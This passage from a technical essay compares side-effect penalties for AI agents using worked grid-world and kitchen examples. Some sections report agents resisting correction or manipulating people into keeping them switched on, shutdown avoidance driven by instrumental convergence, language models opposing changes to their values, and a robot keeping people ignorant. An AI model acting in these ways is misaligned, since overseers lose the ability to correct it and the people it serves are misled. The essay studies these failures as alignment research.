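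The lower bound on what a person can still get is what the robot can achieve for them, which may be far less than the person could achieve before. Suppose an owner could achieve 10 alone before the robot started, and the robot's work reduces this to 3. If the robot could achieve 8 for the owner and still can, the owner gets 8 through the robot and loses only 2. If the robot could only ever achieve 4, the owner loses 6, even though the robot's abilities haven't changed.

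*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) turns the argument into a mathematical model. A person knows the true goal, while the robot knows only how probable each possible goal is. At a random moment the person tells the robot the goal, and from then on the robot pursues it as well as it can. The paper compares the robot to an Uber driver without a passenger, who should wait close to many likely customers.

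If the person has the same probability *p* of revealing the goal at every step, the robot does best before that moment by maximising

R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × V̄(s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here R̄(s) is the reward for being in state *s*, averaged over the possible goals, and V̄(s) is the average return the robot could get from *s* if it knew the goal.

For example, take γ = 0.9 and a robot that can wait in one of two places. The first place earns 1 per step on average but has no way out, so V̄ is 10. The second earns 0.5 per step on average, but the robot can go from there to wherever the goal requires, and V̄ is 20. The second place is better once *p* exceeds about 5%. Krakovna and colleagues' reward is approximately the special case in which the true goal is to reach a single state and every state is equally likely to be the goal.

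Turner and colleagues used this model to evaluate attainable utility preservation in two of the earlier grids. For each of 1,000 random goals, they corrected each agent after ten steps and counted its reward before and after the correction. In Options, where the side effect is pushing a crate into a corner, the agent with the penalty beat an ordinary agent on 78% of the goals. In Damage, where the side effect is bumping into a person, it beat the ordinary agent on only 49%.

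Turner and colleagues are unsure why the two grids differ. Damage is the more relevant grid for protecting other people, and its result suggests that harming a person may hardly affect a robot's ability to pursue a typical random goal. In both grids, the agent with the penalty did much better than the ordinary agent when the true goal explicitly counted the side effect as bad. It also did almost as well as the ordinary agent when the researchers reversed that goal, so it had kept the ability to pursue either goal.

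The person in this model can only state the goal, so their prospects are the same as the robot's by assumption. Filan made a similar point on AXRP, and Turner agreed: preserving the robot's abilities comes close to preserving a person's if the robot is their main way of getting things done. A robot that keeps its ability to cook gives less protection to someone who mostly cooks for themselves.

### Whether the agent stays correctable

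In the model, the moment of correction doesn't depend on what the robot does, so the robot can't delay it. Turner and colleagues warn that a real robot might prevent people from correcting it so that it can pursue its present goal, or might go too far away for anyone to reach easily. On AXRP, Turner said that attainable utility preservation assumes some ability to correct the agent. Without that ability, the agent would go on pursuing a modest version of the wrong goal indefinitely.

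Preserving options can even give an agent a reason to resist correction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the argument that agents tend to avoid states that lead only to themselves, such as being switched off, because these states rule out all others. The simplest form of the future-task reward has this problem, since a robot that is off can't reach any goal.

A reference state only partly solves the problem. If the robot would have been switched off anyway, its abilities in the reference state are also zero, and it loses nothing. But people might switch it off because of something it did. If it had done nothing, it would still be running, so the comparison counts the shutdown as the loss of every future task.

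Attainable utility preservation does better in one test, where the agent will be switched off by default. Turner told Filan that with many settings of the penalty, the agent lets this happen, because the penalty also counts gains in ability. However, Turner did not think the method helps much against an agent that manipulates people into leaving it on, and would not call a sufficiently capable agent of this kind corrigible.

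Designers may therefore have to add correctability separately. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that a designer can convert any goal that places no value on the agent keeping its present goal into one under which the agent accepts updates. Under a further condition, the agent's best behaviour is otherwise the same as under the original goal. The agent could also have a future-task term, but the theorem applies to the goal as a whole, so the designer would have to convert the original goal and the term together.

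Current systems may not accept correction by default. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examined how language models value described futures, including futures in which the model's own preference between two outcomes has been reversed. Larger models were more opposed to such changes. This is evidence about preferences between descriptions, and a model might behave differently when someone actually retrains it.

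Correction also takes time. Turner expected such methods to work less well when an agent must make irreversible choices quickly and the right choice depends on the true goal. They are better suited to situations where the agent can safely wait until someone tells it what to do.

### Whether the agent can act in a person's place

Turner acknowledged that the robot's ability to achieve a goal isn't always a good measure of what the person gets. For example, a robot might be able to drink coffee faster than its owner. If the goal is "drink coffee", the robot can fully preserve its own ability to do so and still leave the owner without any.

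Describing the goal as an outcome for the owner helps. A robot can achieve "the owner has had a cup of coffee" only if there is coffee left and the owner can drink it. But the designer must then include the owner in the description of the environment, which requires knowing something about the owner.

Some activities also lose their point when someone else does them. If a robot crushes its owner's fingers under a piano lid, its own ability to play is little comfort to the owner. Correcting the robot doesn't restore what the owner wanted, and a list of tasks such as "play this sonata" wouldn't show any loss, because the robot can still play it.

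### How much one person's task counts

Both arguments require the term to give enough weight to the task that a person cares about. For the decrease-only form, we can calculate how much protection a given weight provides. Let ℓᵢ be the agent's loss on task *i* compared with the reference state, or 0 if there is no loss. The total weighted loss is

L = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ

No part of this sum is negative, so the part for any one task *k* can't be larger than the total. It follows that

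ℓₖ ≤ L / wₖ

Even when the total L is small, the loss on a task with a small weight can therefore be large. Suppose a household robot has a list of 1,000 equally weighted tasks, each worth between 0 and 1. Losing one completely adds only 0.001 to L. Two shortcuts would each gain the robot 0.05 on its current task.

| Shortcut | Tasks lost completely | L | Penalty with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break a vase | 200 | 0.2 | 2 |
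| Use up one resident's lactose-free milk | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The robot spares the vase and uses up the milk. To protect the milk, β would have to be above 50. But then any job that unavoidably rules out more than 20 tasks would carry a penalty above 1, so a robot that gets a reward of 1 for the job would score higher by not doing it.

A guarantee for every task requires a much larger β. Doing nothing gives L = 0, so a robot that can gain at most 1 from its job never accepts an L above 1/β. Its loss on task *k* is then at most 1/(βwₖ). With 1,000 equal weights, β must be at least 10,000 for this bound to rule out a loss of more than 0.1 on any one task.

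If the robot estimates its term from a random sample of ten tasks, as Krakovna and colleagues' agents did, the sample will include the resident's task only 1% of the time. A designer who knows about the resident can raise that task's weight to 0.05, which increases the penalty for using up the milk to 0.5. But the method then loses the advantage of requiring no knowledge of other people.

The result is different if every state of the environment is a goal, as in Krakovna and colleagues' own version. Suppose a state consists of ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the vase is whole and whether there is lactose-free milk, which makes 1,024 possible states. Using up the milk for good rules out the half in which there is milk, and breaking the vase also rules out half. The resident's need therefore counts as much as anything else, as long as the state description includes it.

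But each further irreversible change rules out only half of the remaining states. If the robot's task requires nine such changes, a tenth adds just 1/1,024 to the loss (ignoring distances). A resident whose milk is the tenth item gets about as little protection as in the list of 1,000 tasks.

The same problem can arise with the off switch. Nayebi's impact term averages the changes in its scores, so with 1,000 scores, disabling the switch would add only 0.001 to the term if no other score changed. The separate term for switch access avoids this.

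### Sufficient conditions

A self-regarding term protects a person who shares the agent's needs and abilities if all of the following hold:

- The person uses the environment only after the agent has finished.
- The agent's list of future tasks includes everything the person will need to do there.
- Any change that makes one of these tasks harder for the person makes it harder for the agent by at least as much.
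- The agent's future tasks require as much of any limited supply as all the people who come after it will need.
- The penalty for each loss that matters is larger than anything the agent could gain by causing it.

A person who doesn't share the agent's needs or abilities can still rely on it if a different set of conditions holds:

- The person notices what is wrong and can reach the agent while it is still able to help.
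- The agent accepts the correction and has not manipulated the person into withholding it.
- The agent stays available and has time for the request.
- The agent can do the task about as well as the person could have done it before, and the person doesn't mind who does it.
- The term gives this task enough weight to keep the agent able to do it.

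## Where the two approaches part: abilities, position, access and knowledge

A student with a peanut allergy can't safely cook on a worktop with traces of peanut, but a robot can. A term based on the robot's own future options therefore gives it no reason to remove the peanut. The same problem arises when the robot and the student start from different places, can enter different rooms or know different things.

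### Abilities

Alamdari and colleagues tested differences in ability in the same simulated kitchen where both kinds of term had led the acting agent to close the fridge. In Peanut, preparing food contaminates the kitchen. Cleaning it takes one step and is enough if the next agent has no allergies. An agent with allergies can cook there only if the acting agent disinfects the kitchen, which takes two steps. In Salt, the next agent can't finish its task unless the acting agent puts the salt shaker back on the shelves. The acting agent is tall, while the next agent is shorter and takes longer to get anything from the top shelf.

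The table gives each agent's step difference, or the extra steps it took.

| Acting agent's reward | Peanut: acting agent | Peanut: next agent | Salt: acting agent | Salt: next agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0 | cannot cook | 0 | cannot finish |
| With self-regarding term | 1 | cannot cook | 1 | 1 |
| With other-regarding term | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In Peanut, the self-regarding agent cleans but does not disinfect, and a larger weight would not change this. Disinfecting uses a step and adds nothing to the weighted term, because the agent's own next meal takes just as many steps in a clean kitchen as in a disinfected one.

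The salt example is a milder case. Putting the shaker back takes the acting agent one step whichever shelf it uses, and a tall agent can presumably reach both shelves equally well later. The self-regarding agent therefore had no reason to prefer either shelf and happened to use the top one. Giving even a tiny weight to the shorter agent's return would have led it to choose the lower shelf.

Making every state a possible future task, as Krakovna and colleagues do, would not help much in Peanut. The tasks would then include states in which the kitchen is free of peanut, but the robot can still reach these because it can always disinfect the kitchen in two steps. With γ = 0.99, a goal two steps further away keeps 98% of its value, so the term barely falls even though the allergic student cannot cook at all. The term measures how easily the robot could undo the damage, and the student may not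 be able to undo it.

### Position

Two agents with the same abilities can still want an object in different places. In another example by Alamdari and colleagues, six agents want to play with the same doll. They enter separately, each through its own entrance, and leave the way they came. Each step carries a penalty of 1. Agent 1 is the learner, and its auxiliary reward has a weight of 10. Without an auxiliary reward, agent 1 takes the doll with it when it leaves.

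To count the steps, we can put the example in a straight corridor. Agent 1 enters at square 0, agents 2 to 5 enter at squares 2, 3, 4 and 5, and agent 6 enters at square 12. The doll starts at square 9. Agent 1 has to walk to the doll and back in any case, so it can put the doll down anywhere on its way home without taking extra steps. The other five agents are equally likely to come next.

| Auxiliary reward | Square where agent 1 leaves the doll | Average round trip for the other five | Longest round trip | Agent 6's round trip |
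|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease-only form | 9 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| Worst-case return | 7 | 7.6 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected return | 4 | 4.8 | 16 | 16 |
| Self-regarding term | 0 | 10.4 | 24 | 24 |

Agent 1 follows the same pattern in the original grid. With the expected return, it puts the doll close to most of the agents, and with the worst-case return, it minimises the distance for the agent furthest away. In the decrease-only form, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make agent 6 worse off. With the self-regarding term, agent 1 leaves the doll at its own entrance. In our corridor, that placement makes the others slightly worse off on average than if agent 1 had put the doll back where it found it, and agent 6 has to walk four times as far.

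This result comes partly from a simplification, because the self-regarding version in this example has no reference state and so agent 1 gains by bringing the doll closer to itself. If we instead compare with the starting state and give no credit for gains, every square from 0 to 9 scores the same, and agent 1 has no reason either to carry the doll home or to leave it near the others.

Differences in position are easy to correct if the designer knows where people enter. The robot can calculate how well it could do the task from each entrance instead of only from its own. In the corridor, where all the agents have the same goal and abilities, averaging over the other five entrances gives exactly the expected return. The designer needs a list of entrances but no information about the people who use them.

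### Access

Some people can't enter every room that the robot can. Alamdari and colleagues use the example of a locked mail room with a single key. The acting agent picks up the key, collects a package and then has to leave the key in Room 1, Room 2 or the Common Area. Five other agents, A to E, may want to collect a package later. Only C and D can enter Room 1, everyone but E can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the Common Area.

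The auxiliary reward, which is the version based on skills, equals the weight α₂ times the share of the other agents who could reach the key and so start collecting a package.

| α₂ | Where the acting agent leaves the key | Who can use it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1 | C, D | 40% |
| 5 | Room 2 | A, B, C, D | 80% |
| 25 | Common Area | all five | 100% |

Each step lowers the agent's reward by 1, so we can calculate how many extra steps it will take to help the others. Room 2 raises the share by 0.4 compared with Room 1. That is worth 0.4 steps when α₂ is 1 and 2 steps when it is 5, so Room 2 must be one or two steps further away. The Common Area adds another 0.2, which is worth 1 step when α₂ is 5 and 5 steps when it is 25.

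With α₂ = 1, the agent leaves the key in Room 1, as it would without any auxiliary reward, because that is the nearest place to leave it. In Craft-World, by contrast, a small coefficient was enough to prevent the worst side effect because returning the key took almost no extra effort.

Agent E gets access only at the highest weight, because it is one of five. If there were a hundred agents and only E could not enter Room 2, the Common Area would add 0.01 to the share, and a weight of 25 would offset only a quarter of a step. An average over people can therefore give little weight to someone with unusual needs, just as an average over a long list of future tasks can give little weight to an unusual task. A worst-case version would avoid this, because its value is 0 in either room and 1 in the Common Area. The agent would go to the Common Area once α₂ exceeded the number of extra steps, however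 many other agents there were.

If this reward counted the acting agent's own future returns instead of other agents', the agent would still choose Room 1 at any weight, because it can enter all three places and could collect another package wherever the key is.

People may also mind others entering a place that they can enter themselves. In another example from Alamdari and colleagues, agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path to the exit and loses 20 if anyone walks through it. The acting agent walks through when agent 2's coefficient is 0 and goes around when it is 1. When it is 10, the acting agent loses 50 by building a fence, which forces agent 3 to go around as well. If the fence prevents one crossing by agent 3, building it is worthwhile once agent 2's coefficient is above 2.5, or slightly more if we count agent 3's longer walk. Under a self-regarding term, a robot with no garden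 of its own would have no reason to go around or build the fence, unless its own future tasks needed the plants.

### Knowledge

A robot that moves a pan to another cupboard can still find it, but the next cook doesn't know where it is. Suppose the robot moves the pan from cupboard A, three steps from the door, to cupboard B, which is two steps from the door and four from A. Someone who knew about the move would save a step. The next cook either walks to A and then to B, taking seven steps instead of three, or looks only in A and never finds the pan.

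A value function that assumes optimal behaviour and full knowledge therefore scores the move as a gain of 1, although the cook loses 4 or can't cook at all. A self-regarding term has the same error, because it is based on the best route of a robot that knows where the pan is. The loss appears only if we calculate the cook's return from what the cook will actually do.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) calls such cases epistemic side effects, meaning changes in what someone knows or believes that the agent's objective did not specify. The result can be a false belief, such as expecting to find a cake that someone else has eaten, or ignorance, such as not knowing your password because someone changed it without telling you. Even a true belief can do harm. If an assistant correctly tells Bob that the mall is open during a pandemic, and Bob wrongly thinks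 it is safe there, he may go and get infected.

They adapt the considerate reward to people who can't see everything. An ordinary value function U(s) depends only on the state, but a person who can't see into a cupboard can't act on what is in it. They therefore use a value function V(h, s), where *h* is the history of what the person has observed. The history determines what the person will do, and the state determines what happens when they do it. On its last move, the robot receives

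α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × (expected value of V(h, s′))

where the expectation covers the different policies the person might follow. If the person saw nothing of what the robot did, *h* is empty.

Klassen and colleagues tested this in a kitchen with two cupboards. In experiments A to C, the robot takes utensils from the corner cupboard and dishes from the right one, and can put them back in either. The person expects everything to be in its old place. In experiment D, the floor is wet, which the person can't see, and a warning sign stands in the robot's way. In experiment E, the robot has opened a cupboard that contains expired food. The table gives the person's loss under three versions of the robot's reward.

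| Experiment | Task reward only | Considerate, assuming the person sees everything | Considerate, using what the person has observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wants dishes, checks both cupboards | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: wants utensils, checks both cupboards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: wants dishes, checks one cupboard | cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| D: wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E: expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

With only its task reward, the robot puts everything in the corner cupboard, which is quickest. If it assumes that the person sees everything, it puts everything in the right cupboard, where such a person would need fewer steps. If it uses the person's observations, it returns each item to its old place, which lowers its own reward by 4.

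In D, the robot knocks over the sign if it assumes that people can see the wet floor anyway. A robot that considers what the person can observe takes two extra steps to go around the sign. In E, this robot takes one extra step to close the cupboard, because otherwise the person would notice the food, eat it without realising it had expired, and get sick.

How many extra steps the robot will take for the sake of the utensils depends on the weight, which was 4.01. If everything is in the right cupboard, someone looking for utensils loses one step. The robot gives this an even chance, for an expected loss of 0.5 steps. With a weight of 4.01, the robot will take two extra steps to avoid that loss, but not three. With a weight of 1, as in Peanut and Salt, it would not take even one.

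A self-regarding term can cover epistemic side effects on the robot itself. Klassen and colleagues imagine a robot that clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder and no longer knows exactly where they are. A term based on what the robot will know later counts this as a loss, but it doesn't count anyone else's confusion.

The extended reward counts a false belief only if it lowers the person's return, so the robot can otherwise mislead people without penalty. It also can't easily represent someone who simply wants to know where an object is, because the reward depends on the state of the kitchen and not on anyone's beliefs. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest modelling beliefs explicitly.

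The reward can also encourage a robot to keep people ignorant. In E, the person is better off not seeing the food, so the robot hides it, although telling them that it has expired would be better for them if the robot could do so. An earlier workshop version by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, mentions a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting its readers.

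Another gap is that someone has to supply the person's policy. In the experiments, the researchers wrote the possible policies by hand. The workshop version suggests that the robot could simulate the person by sampling possible goals and learning to reach them using only what the person can observe. But this assumes that the person can take the same actions as the robot, which repeats the mistake in Peanut and Salt. A simulated person who has learned to search well would also check both cupboards, unlike the person in experiment C.

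It may also be hard to notice when the robot gets this wrong. In a talk also titled *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith points out that we can see a physical side effect and respond to it, but we can't inspect what is in someone's head. A designer who sees a broken vase can tell that the penalty failed, but a cook who looks in the wrong cupboard may just think they forgot where the pan was.

### What a list of people leaves out

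In all these cases, the other-regarding term works better because someone has described the next person correctly. It protects only the people who have been described. If the mail-room designer had forgotten agent E, leaving the key in Room 2 would have served everyone on the list, and the robot would not have moved it to the Common Area however heavily the term was weighted. The self-regarding term would not have helped E either, but it can protect people the designer has left out when the damage also limits the robot.

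In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of term in one environment. The environment is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal quickly, and smashing a vat can shorten its path. In some layouts, a person is trapped in the vat.

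The researchers add two terms to the task reward. The first penalizes side effects based on the agent's own Q-values for random rewards, much like attainable utility preservation. The second, an empathy term, uses what the agent has learned from its own experience to estimate how well off the trapped person is. Because the agent gets stuck if it enters a vat, it can learn that being trapped is bad. The table shows results for three of the six layouts.

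| Layout | Desired outcome | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat on the shortest path | vat stays whole | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Person in a vat on the shortest path | person freed | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Person in a vat off the path | person freed | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

When the vat is empty, the empathy term covers no one, so the agent smashes the vat. The model leaves out the vat's owner and anyone who might need water later. The self-regarding penalty protects the vat without any information about these people. But when someone is trapped in the vat, the same penalty makes the agent leave them there. It even prevents the accidental rescues that happened when the agent smashed the vat just to take a shortcut.

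The agent with both terms got the desired outcome in all three layouts. In two other layouts, where it could free the person and still leave other vats whole, it saved no more vats than the agent with only the empathy term. The shares were 50% for both agents in one layout, and 52% with both terms compared with 56% with empathy alone in the other. The experiment also tests whether the agent will rescue someone who was already in trouble, which is different from avoiding harm. The empathy term works here because being trapped is bad for both the agent and the person, which would not be true of an allergy.

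Designers can also leave out things that people want. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues reduced the damage to green patterns with a goal that nobody had designed to protect them. An other-regarding term would have required the value function of someone who cares about green patterns, and a designer who could write that function would already have known what to protect. A handwritten list of value functions therefore misses unforeseen effects, as a handwritten penalty does.

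Some uses of an object don't occur to anyone until later. Suppose a robot is tidying a shed and finds a stack of spare roof tiles. The designer has listed everyone who uses the shed, and all these people want is to get to their bicycles. Throwing the tiles away makes that easier, so the expected-return variant rewards the robot for doing it. If the roof leaks the next winter, there will be no spare tiles to repair it with. If every state of the shed counts as a possible goal instead, throwing the tiles away makes every goal that includes them unreachable. That is half of the goals if the state records only whether the tiles are there. The robot then has a reason to keep the tiles even though nobody has thought of the roof.

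The same calculation protects things that nobody will ever want. In the kitchen with the expired food, a robot would help the person most by throwing the food away. A self-regarding term would count that as a loss, because the robot could no longer reach any state with the food in the cupboard.

A penalty based on the agent's own options gives absent people little protection from harm that ends when the robot leaves. In Yang and colleagues' grids, an assistant trained for one user sometimes stood on a bystander's goal or froze the bystander for three steps. The assistant could stop at any moment without losing any of its own abilities. The penalty would be more effective against an assistant that pushes a box into a corner and can't get it back out.

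A wrong description of the other agents can be worse than none. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues warn in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that an agent with an inappropriate list might cause more side effects by trying to help. In the corridor with the doll, suppose agents 2 to 5 have moved away and only agent 6 still comes. The expected-return robot, whose list still includes the other four, puts the doll at square 4 for their sake, and agent 6's round trip grows from 6 steps to 16.

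### What the kitchen comparison tests

The two versions compared in Peanut and Salt differed only in whether the agent calculated the next agent's return or its own, so the comparison is a fair test of whose abilities a term should count.

The considerate agent, however, knew the next agent's value function with certainty, because Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had trained the next agents in advance and used the results in its reward. Peanut therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that an agent serves the next cook better if it has correct information about that cook rather than about itself, but it does not show that a robot could find out about the allergy. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they did not try to address how to acquire a realistic set of value functions.

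Uncertainty could remove the advantage. Suppose a missed meal counts as 30 lost steps and the weight is 1. If the robot estimates that 5% of the students have an allergy, not disinfecting has an expected loss of 1.5 steps, so the extra step is worth taking. If it estimates that only 2% do, the expected loss is 0.6 steps, and the considerate robot leaves the kitchen clean but not disinfected, as the self-regarding one does.

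Unlike the original method of Krakovna and colleagues, the self-regarding version knew the next task and had no reference state. Neither difference explains the result in Peanut, because the original method would give almost no weight to contamination that the robot can remove in two steps.

In two of the four kitchen scenarios that Alamdari and colleagues designed, the two terms led to different behaviour. The scenarios were meant to illustrate properties of their method, so we can't use them to estimate how often the two approaches would differ in a real kitchen.

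To test whether a robot can learn enough about others, researchers could generate many kitchens and many visitors who differ in height, allergies, access and knowledge. They would then compare five acting agents:

- one with no auxiliary reward;
- one with the original future-task reward, including its reference state;
- one that knows the visitors' true value functions;
- one that has to estimate those value functions from watching a limited number of visits;
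- one that combines these estimates with the future-task reward.

The number of visits matters because rare needs are easy to miss. If one visitor in twenty has an allergy, a robot has a 60% chance of seeing no allergic visitors in ten visits, and a 5% chance of seeing none in sixty. Even then, watching may not be enough, because an allergic visitor who avoids the kitchen looks like someone who isn't hungry.

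The researchers should report the losses of the worst-off visitors as well as the average loss, and include some visitors and tasks that the robot has never observed. The most informative comparison would be between the agent with estimated value functions and the agent with the future-task reward. If the estimates helped familiar visitors but left unfamiliar ones worse off than the future-task reward did, the agent with both terms would show whether a designer can get the benefits of each.

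## Agents acting at the same time: interference, unrequested help and power

A robot rewarded for keeping its own future tasks possible has a reason to take a diner's sushi off the conveyor belt, because no future task can involve the sushi once the diner has eaten it.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid. The belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions, and the diner eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. Its fastest route to the goal doesn't involve taking the sushi, so it has to make a detour to take it. The table gives the average number of times per episode that the agent took the sushi.

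| Auxiliary reward | Interference per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Reversibility | 0 |
| Future tasks, exact, no reference state | 1 |
| Future tasks, exact, with reference state | 0 |
| Future tasks, neural network, no reference state | 0.64 |
| Future tasks, neural network, with reference state | 0.05 |

The reversibility reward passes the test only because it is always 0. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the agent can never restore the starting state. With the exact future-task reward, the agent took the sushi every time until the researchers added a reference state. The reference state also helped the neural-network agent, which still took the sushi in about one in twenty episodes.

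### How the reference state removes the incentive

To define interference, Krakovna and colleagues set the task reward to 0, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward. Let W(π) be the total discounted auxiliary reward that the agent can expect from the starting state under policy π. There is an interference incentive if some policy π satisfies

W(π) > W(baseline policy)

In other words, the agent could gain by departing from the baseline policy even when it has no task to do.

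The simplest example has two states, here called "dish on the belt" and "dish eaten". The agent can let the diner eat the dish, which is the baseline policy, or keep the dish on the belt. Eating the dish is irreversible. Suppose each state is equally likely to be the future goal, γ is 0.9 and β is 1.

While the dish is on the belt, the first goal is worth 1 and the second 0.9, because the second is one step away. The average is 0.95. Once the diner has eaten, the first goal is worth 0 and the second 1, so the average is 0.5. At each step the agent receives a tenth of the current average, since 1 − γ is 0.1. If it keeps the dish forever, its total is 0.95. If it lets the diner eat, it receives 0.095 at the first step and 0.45 over the later ones, for a total of 0.545.

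Using a reference state changes the calculation after the first step, because the diner has eaten in the reference state. The goal "dish on the belt" is then worth 0 whatever the agent does. The other goal is worth 0.9 to an agent that has kept the dish and 1 to one that hasn't.

| | Keep the dish | Let the diner eat |
|---|---|---|
| No reference state | 0.95 | 0.545 |
| With reference state | 0.50 | 0.545 |

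Without a reference state, the incentive is hard to avoid by choosing different future tasks. It disappears only if "dish eaten" is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely to be the goal as "dish on the belt", which is 10 times for γ = 0.9 and 100 times for γ = 0.99.

The proof for deterministic environments generalises the second row. A goal is worth γ raised to the larger of *n*, its distance from the agent's state, and *n′*, its distance from the reference state. This value can never exceed γ to the power *n′*, and the agent cannot influence *n′*. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the reference state, so *n* equals *n′*. It therefore receives this maximum for every goal at every step, and no other policy can do better.

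The result depends on a baseline policy that lets the diner eat. On AXRP, Turner considered a different default for environments with no do-nothing action, where the agent would either maintain or maximise its own power. Turner expected both versions of this default to stop the sushi.

The reference state removes the robot's reason to take the sushi, but it gives the robot little reason to leave it for the diner. In the example, keeping the dish forever lowers the robot's total by only 0.045. If the dish were in the robot's way, a small gain on its task would outweigh that loss, and the diner would go hungry.

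### Chance, and disasters that didn't happen

The proof fails when the environment is random. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a robot standing still in a room while a person walks in, with a 10% chance that the person knocks over a vase. The robot should not interfere if the person knocks over the vase, and it should not break the vase itself if the person doesn't.

Suppose the algorithm computes the reference state by simulating the visit separately. A goal that requires a whole vase then counts only if the vase survives both in reality and in the simulation. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, if the robot leaves the person alone and 90% if it stops the person, so the robot again has an incentive to interfere.

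Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare the robot's behaviour with what would have happened on that particular visit. A programmer can do this in a simulator by using the same random numbers twice, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do it anywhere else.

In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri point out a problem that arises even when nothing is random. Suppose a dog would have knocked over the vase if the robot had stood still, but the robot happened to scare it off. The vase is broken in the reference state, so goals that need a whole vase are worth nothing there, and the robot can now break the vase without losing any auxiliary reward.

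Schimpf and Fluri's own example has much higher stakes. An AI prevents the development of a second, hostile AI that would have made most states of the world unreachable. The simulated default still contains the hostile AI, so the first AI's auxiliary reward drops to zero, leaving only its possibly unsafe task reward. Schimpf and Fluri ran no experiments, but this result follows from the formula if the hostile AI leaves no goals within reach. A stepwise comparison avoids this particular problem because it restarts from the actual situation at every step.

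### Help that nobody asked for

An other-regarding term can count the diner's meal directly, but it has to count it at the right time. In Alamdari and colleagues' setting, the others act only after the robot has finished, so the term covers only what they can still gain. If the diner instead eats while the robot is working, this term gives the robot an incentive to delay dinner. Suppose the meal is worth 1. If the diner has eaten by the time the robot finishes, they have nothing left to gain and the term is 0. If the robot takes the dish and gives it back at the end, the term is 1. To remove this incentive, the designer would also have to count what the diner gains while the robot is working.

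Even with the timing right, an other-regarding term can reward an agent for changing things unrelated to its task. In Cookies, one of the kitchen scenarios, the next agent wants to bake. Preheating the oven takes two steps, one to turn it on and one to wait. The acting agent didn't need the oven, but it spent one extra step turning it on, which saved the next agent two. The agent with the self-regarding term did the same, because it knew that baking came next and had no reference state.

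This is interference by Krakovna and colleagues' definition, even though the baker would presumably be pleased, because the definition depends only on why the agent departs from the baseline. Whether turning on the oven is a good idea depends on how likely the next person is to bake. If that probability is 40%, the expected saving is 0.8 steps, and with both caring coefficients at 1 the robot leaves the oven off. With α₂ = 2, it turns the oven on whenever the probability is above 25%, and the oven goes unused if the next person doesn't bake.

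The garden fence protects agent 2's garden but lengthens agent 3's path, so helping one person can burden another. With a coefficient of 10 for agent 2 and 1 for the others, sparing agent 2 a single loss of 20 is worth 200 to the acting agent. Subtracting 50 for the fence leaves 150, so the acting agent would still build it if agent 3 had to walk up to 150 extra steps. With equal coefficients, it would build the fence only if at least three people were going to cross and their detours were short.

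The decrease-only form removes both kinds of help. The robot gets no credit for preheating the oven, because that makes the baker better off than at the start. Building the fence would earn it no credit for agent 2's gain and a penalty for agent 3's longer walk, so it never builds one, whatever the coefficients. The robot itself still walks around the garden, because walking through it would make agent 2 worse off.

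However, the decrease-only form can still reward a robot for preventing losses that other people would cause. In the vase example, the chance of an accident is 10%. If a whole vase is worth 10 to its owner and a broken one 0, the owner's expected value at the start is 9. If the robot leaves the visitor alone, the term is 9 in the 90% of cases where the vase survives (the gain from 9 to 10 doesn't count) and 0 otherwise, which averages 8.1. If the robot locks the visitor out, the term is 9. The robot therefore gains by locking the door, unless the visitor is also on its list and would lose more.

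An experiment with attainable utility preservation (AUP) suggests that the choice of reference state matters here. Turner and colleagues used a grid where the agent can block a pallet moving towards a person. Only the version that compared outcomes with the starting state blocked it. That version measured the agent's own abilities, but Alamdari and colleagues' decrease-only form uses the same reference state. They demonstrated this form only with the doll, which stays still until somebody moves it, and left other reference states to later work.

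### Gains in power

Turner has argued that a badly chosen goal leads to catastrophe mainly because the agent gains power at people's expense. If so, an agent that loses reward whenever it gains power would leave people able to pursue their goals, even if its designer did not know who they were or what they wanted. AUP partly implements this idea by penalizing gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, describes the resulting incentive not to accumulate power or self-improve as a bonus of the method.

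We can compare the methods in a building with ten rooms, each containing one possible job. Doing a job is worth 1 to whoever can enter the room (ignoring distances). The robot can enter five rooms at first, and in each of three cases it gains access to the other five:

- It secretly copies the residents' master key.
- It takes the only master key, which leaves the residents with five rooms instead of ten.
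- It repairs five jammed doors that nobody could open, which gives the residents ten rooms instead of five.

| What the robot does | AUP penalty | Decrease-only future-task penalty | Expected-return term, change for residents | Decrease-only other-regarding term, change for residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the key | λ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the key | λ | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Repairs the doors | λ | 0 | +5 | 0 |

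AUP penalizes all three equally, because the robot's abilities double in all three cases. The decrease-only future-task reward penalizes none of them. Without a reference state, the robot would even get a higher future-task reward for the extra rooms.

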